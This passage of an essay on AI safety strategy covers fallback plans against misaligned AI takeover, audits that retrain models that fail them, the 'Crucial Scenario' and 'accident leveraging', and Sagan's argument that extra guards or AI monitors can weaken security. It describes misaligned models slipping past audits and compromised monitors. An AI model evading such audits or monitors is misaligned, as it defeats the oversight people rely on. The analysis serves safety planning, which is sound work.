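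If alignment looks too hard, the company could let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. This adds two conditions: the company's managers must accept losing the race, and the rivals must use the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think the managers would probably refuse, and they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C even with these fallbacks.

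### Plans that fail gradually

A system has *graceful degradation* if a failure reduces its performance but doesn't make it collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes two places where Plan A has this property. Developers would pause once AI matched the best human experts. If alignment methods didn't work on those systems, guarded data centers and monitoring by other AIs should still contain them. The same containment would fail against a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before anyone builds one. The plan also allows for cheating. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, but a country would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with so few.

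Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages. Staging makes the plan less fragile if each stage reduces the risk on its own, but not if the early stages only prepare for later ones.

Developers can also make a failed attempt at alignment less final. A proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog is to run many kinds of audit in parallel while training a model. If the audits find signs of misalignment, developers return to an earlier point in training and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 50 percent chance of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and the audits catch 90 percent of misaligned ones. The model that finally passes is then aligned with probability

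0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Retrying is dangerous if the training method never works. Ten attempts would then carry a 65 percent chance that a misaligned model goes undetected at least once. Under the proposal, developers should therefore change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

### When preventing an accident removes the motive for a ban

A safeguard can work as intended and still weaken another part of a plan. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with the "Crucial Scenario". In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time.

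This argument requires only that oversight prevent a disaster that would have made a ban more likely. Failure doesn't have to be inevitable, as it is in the argument about Cappelen and colleagues' climber, who is certain to fall. Successful oversight then lowers the chance of a ban, even though the two look like redundant safeguards.

Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near accident leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because preventing one may hardly change the chance of a ban and certainly avoids the deaths. But they add that anyone who takes accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring a license before release, partly because licensing prevents more accidents.

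A simple calculation can make real accidents look acceptable, but it relies on an effect too small for anyone to estimate. Suppose a ban would lower the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, which would save 800 million lives on average in a population of 8 billion. An accident that killed 500,000 people would save as many lives as it took, on average, if it raised the chance of a ban by just 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can even be sure that an accident would make a ban more likely, since a frightened government might start a secret AI project of its own. The deaths would be certain, and the people who died would not have agreed to the gamble.

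Accidents don't reliably lead to bans either. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to cause a ban if it is large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to prevent with a small technical change. They also note that none of their examples of learning from disaster has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

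*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a similar list of conditions from the campaigner Holly Elmore. People must already believe that such an event would prove AI dangerous, they must recognize it quickly, and it must point to an obvious next step. The accident route to a ban therefore also needs several conditions at once. Advocates can work on all three before anything goes wrong, and a near miss may then be enough. In the Crucial Scenario, the technology that saved the city could also have recorded the attack, and publishing the record would have given governments a reason to act without anyone dying.

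### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure because of common causes of failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Extra parts make a system more complex and can bring new common causes of failure. A guard might be working for the thieves, for example. Suppose each honest guard has a 50 percent chance of stopping a theft, but each guard also has a 1 percent chance of being an accomplice who can defeat all the others. With n guards, the chance of stopping a theft is

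0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Guards | Chance of stopping the theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% |
| 6 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 90.3% |
| 20 | 81.8% |

Only one guard needs to be alert, but every guard must be honest, so adding a guard makes it more likely that someone notices an intruder but also adds another person who could be corrupt. AI monitors can create the same problem if each needs access to sensitive systems, because an attacker who takes over any one of them gains that access.

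Shirking happens when people rely on each other to stay alert. If two guards each miss 35 percent of intruders because they expect the other to notice, together they miss about 12 percent, which is worse than a single guard who misses 10 percent. Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system seems safer. If a new safeguard halves the danger of each AI deployment and the company responds by making three times as many deployments, the total risk rises by about half.

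Other researchers have broadly supported Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance, and thought the same issues arise in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. But a simulation only shows what could happen under its assumptions, and doesn't measure how often real guards behave that way. Also, in the software experiments, extra versions of a program usually improved reliability despite their shared faults.

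Sagan's argument is also weaker for safeguards that don't depend on people's attention. A software filter works the same way when a second filter is running, although the engineers who maintain it might become less careful. Developers can reduce all three problems by giving each monitor only the access it needs, making a named person responsible for each layer, and testing each layer with the others switched off. They can also set the limits on deployment before they add a safeguard, so that the extra protection doesn't become a reason to take more risks.
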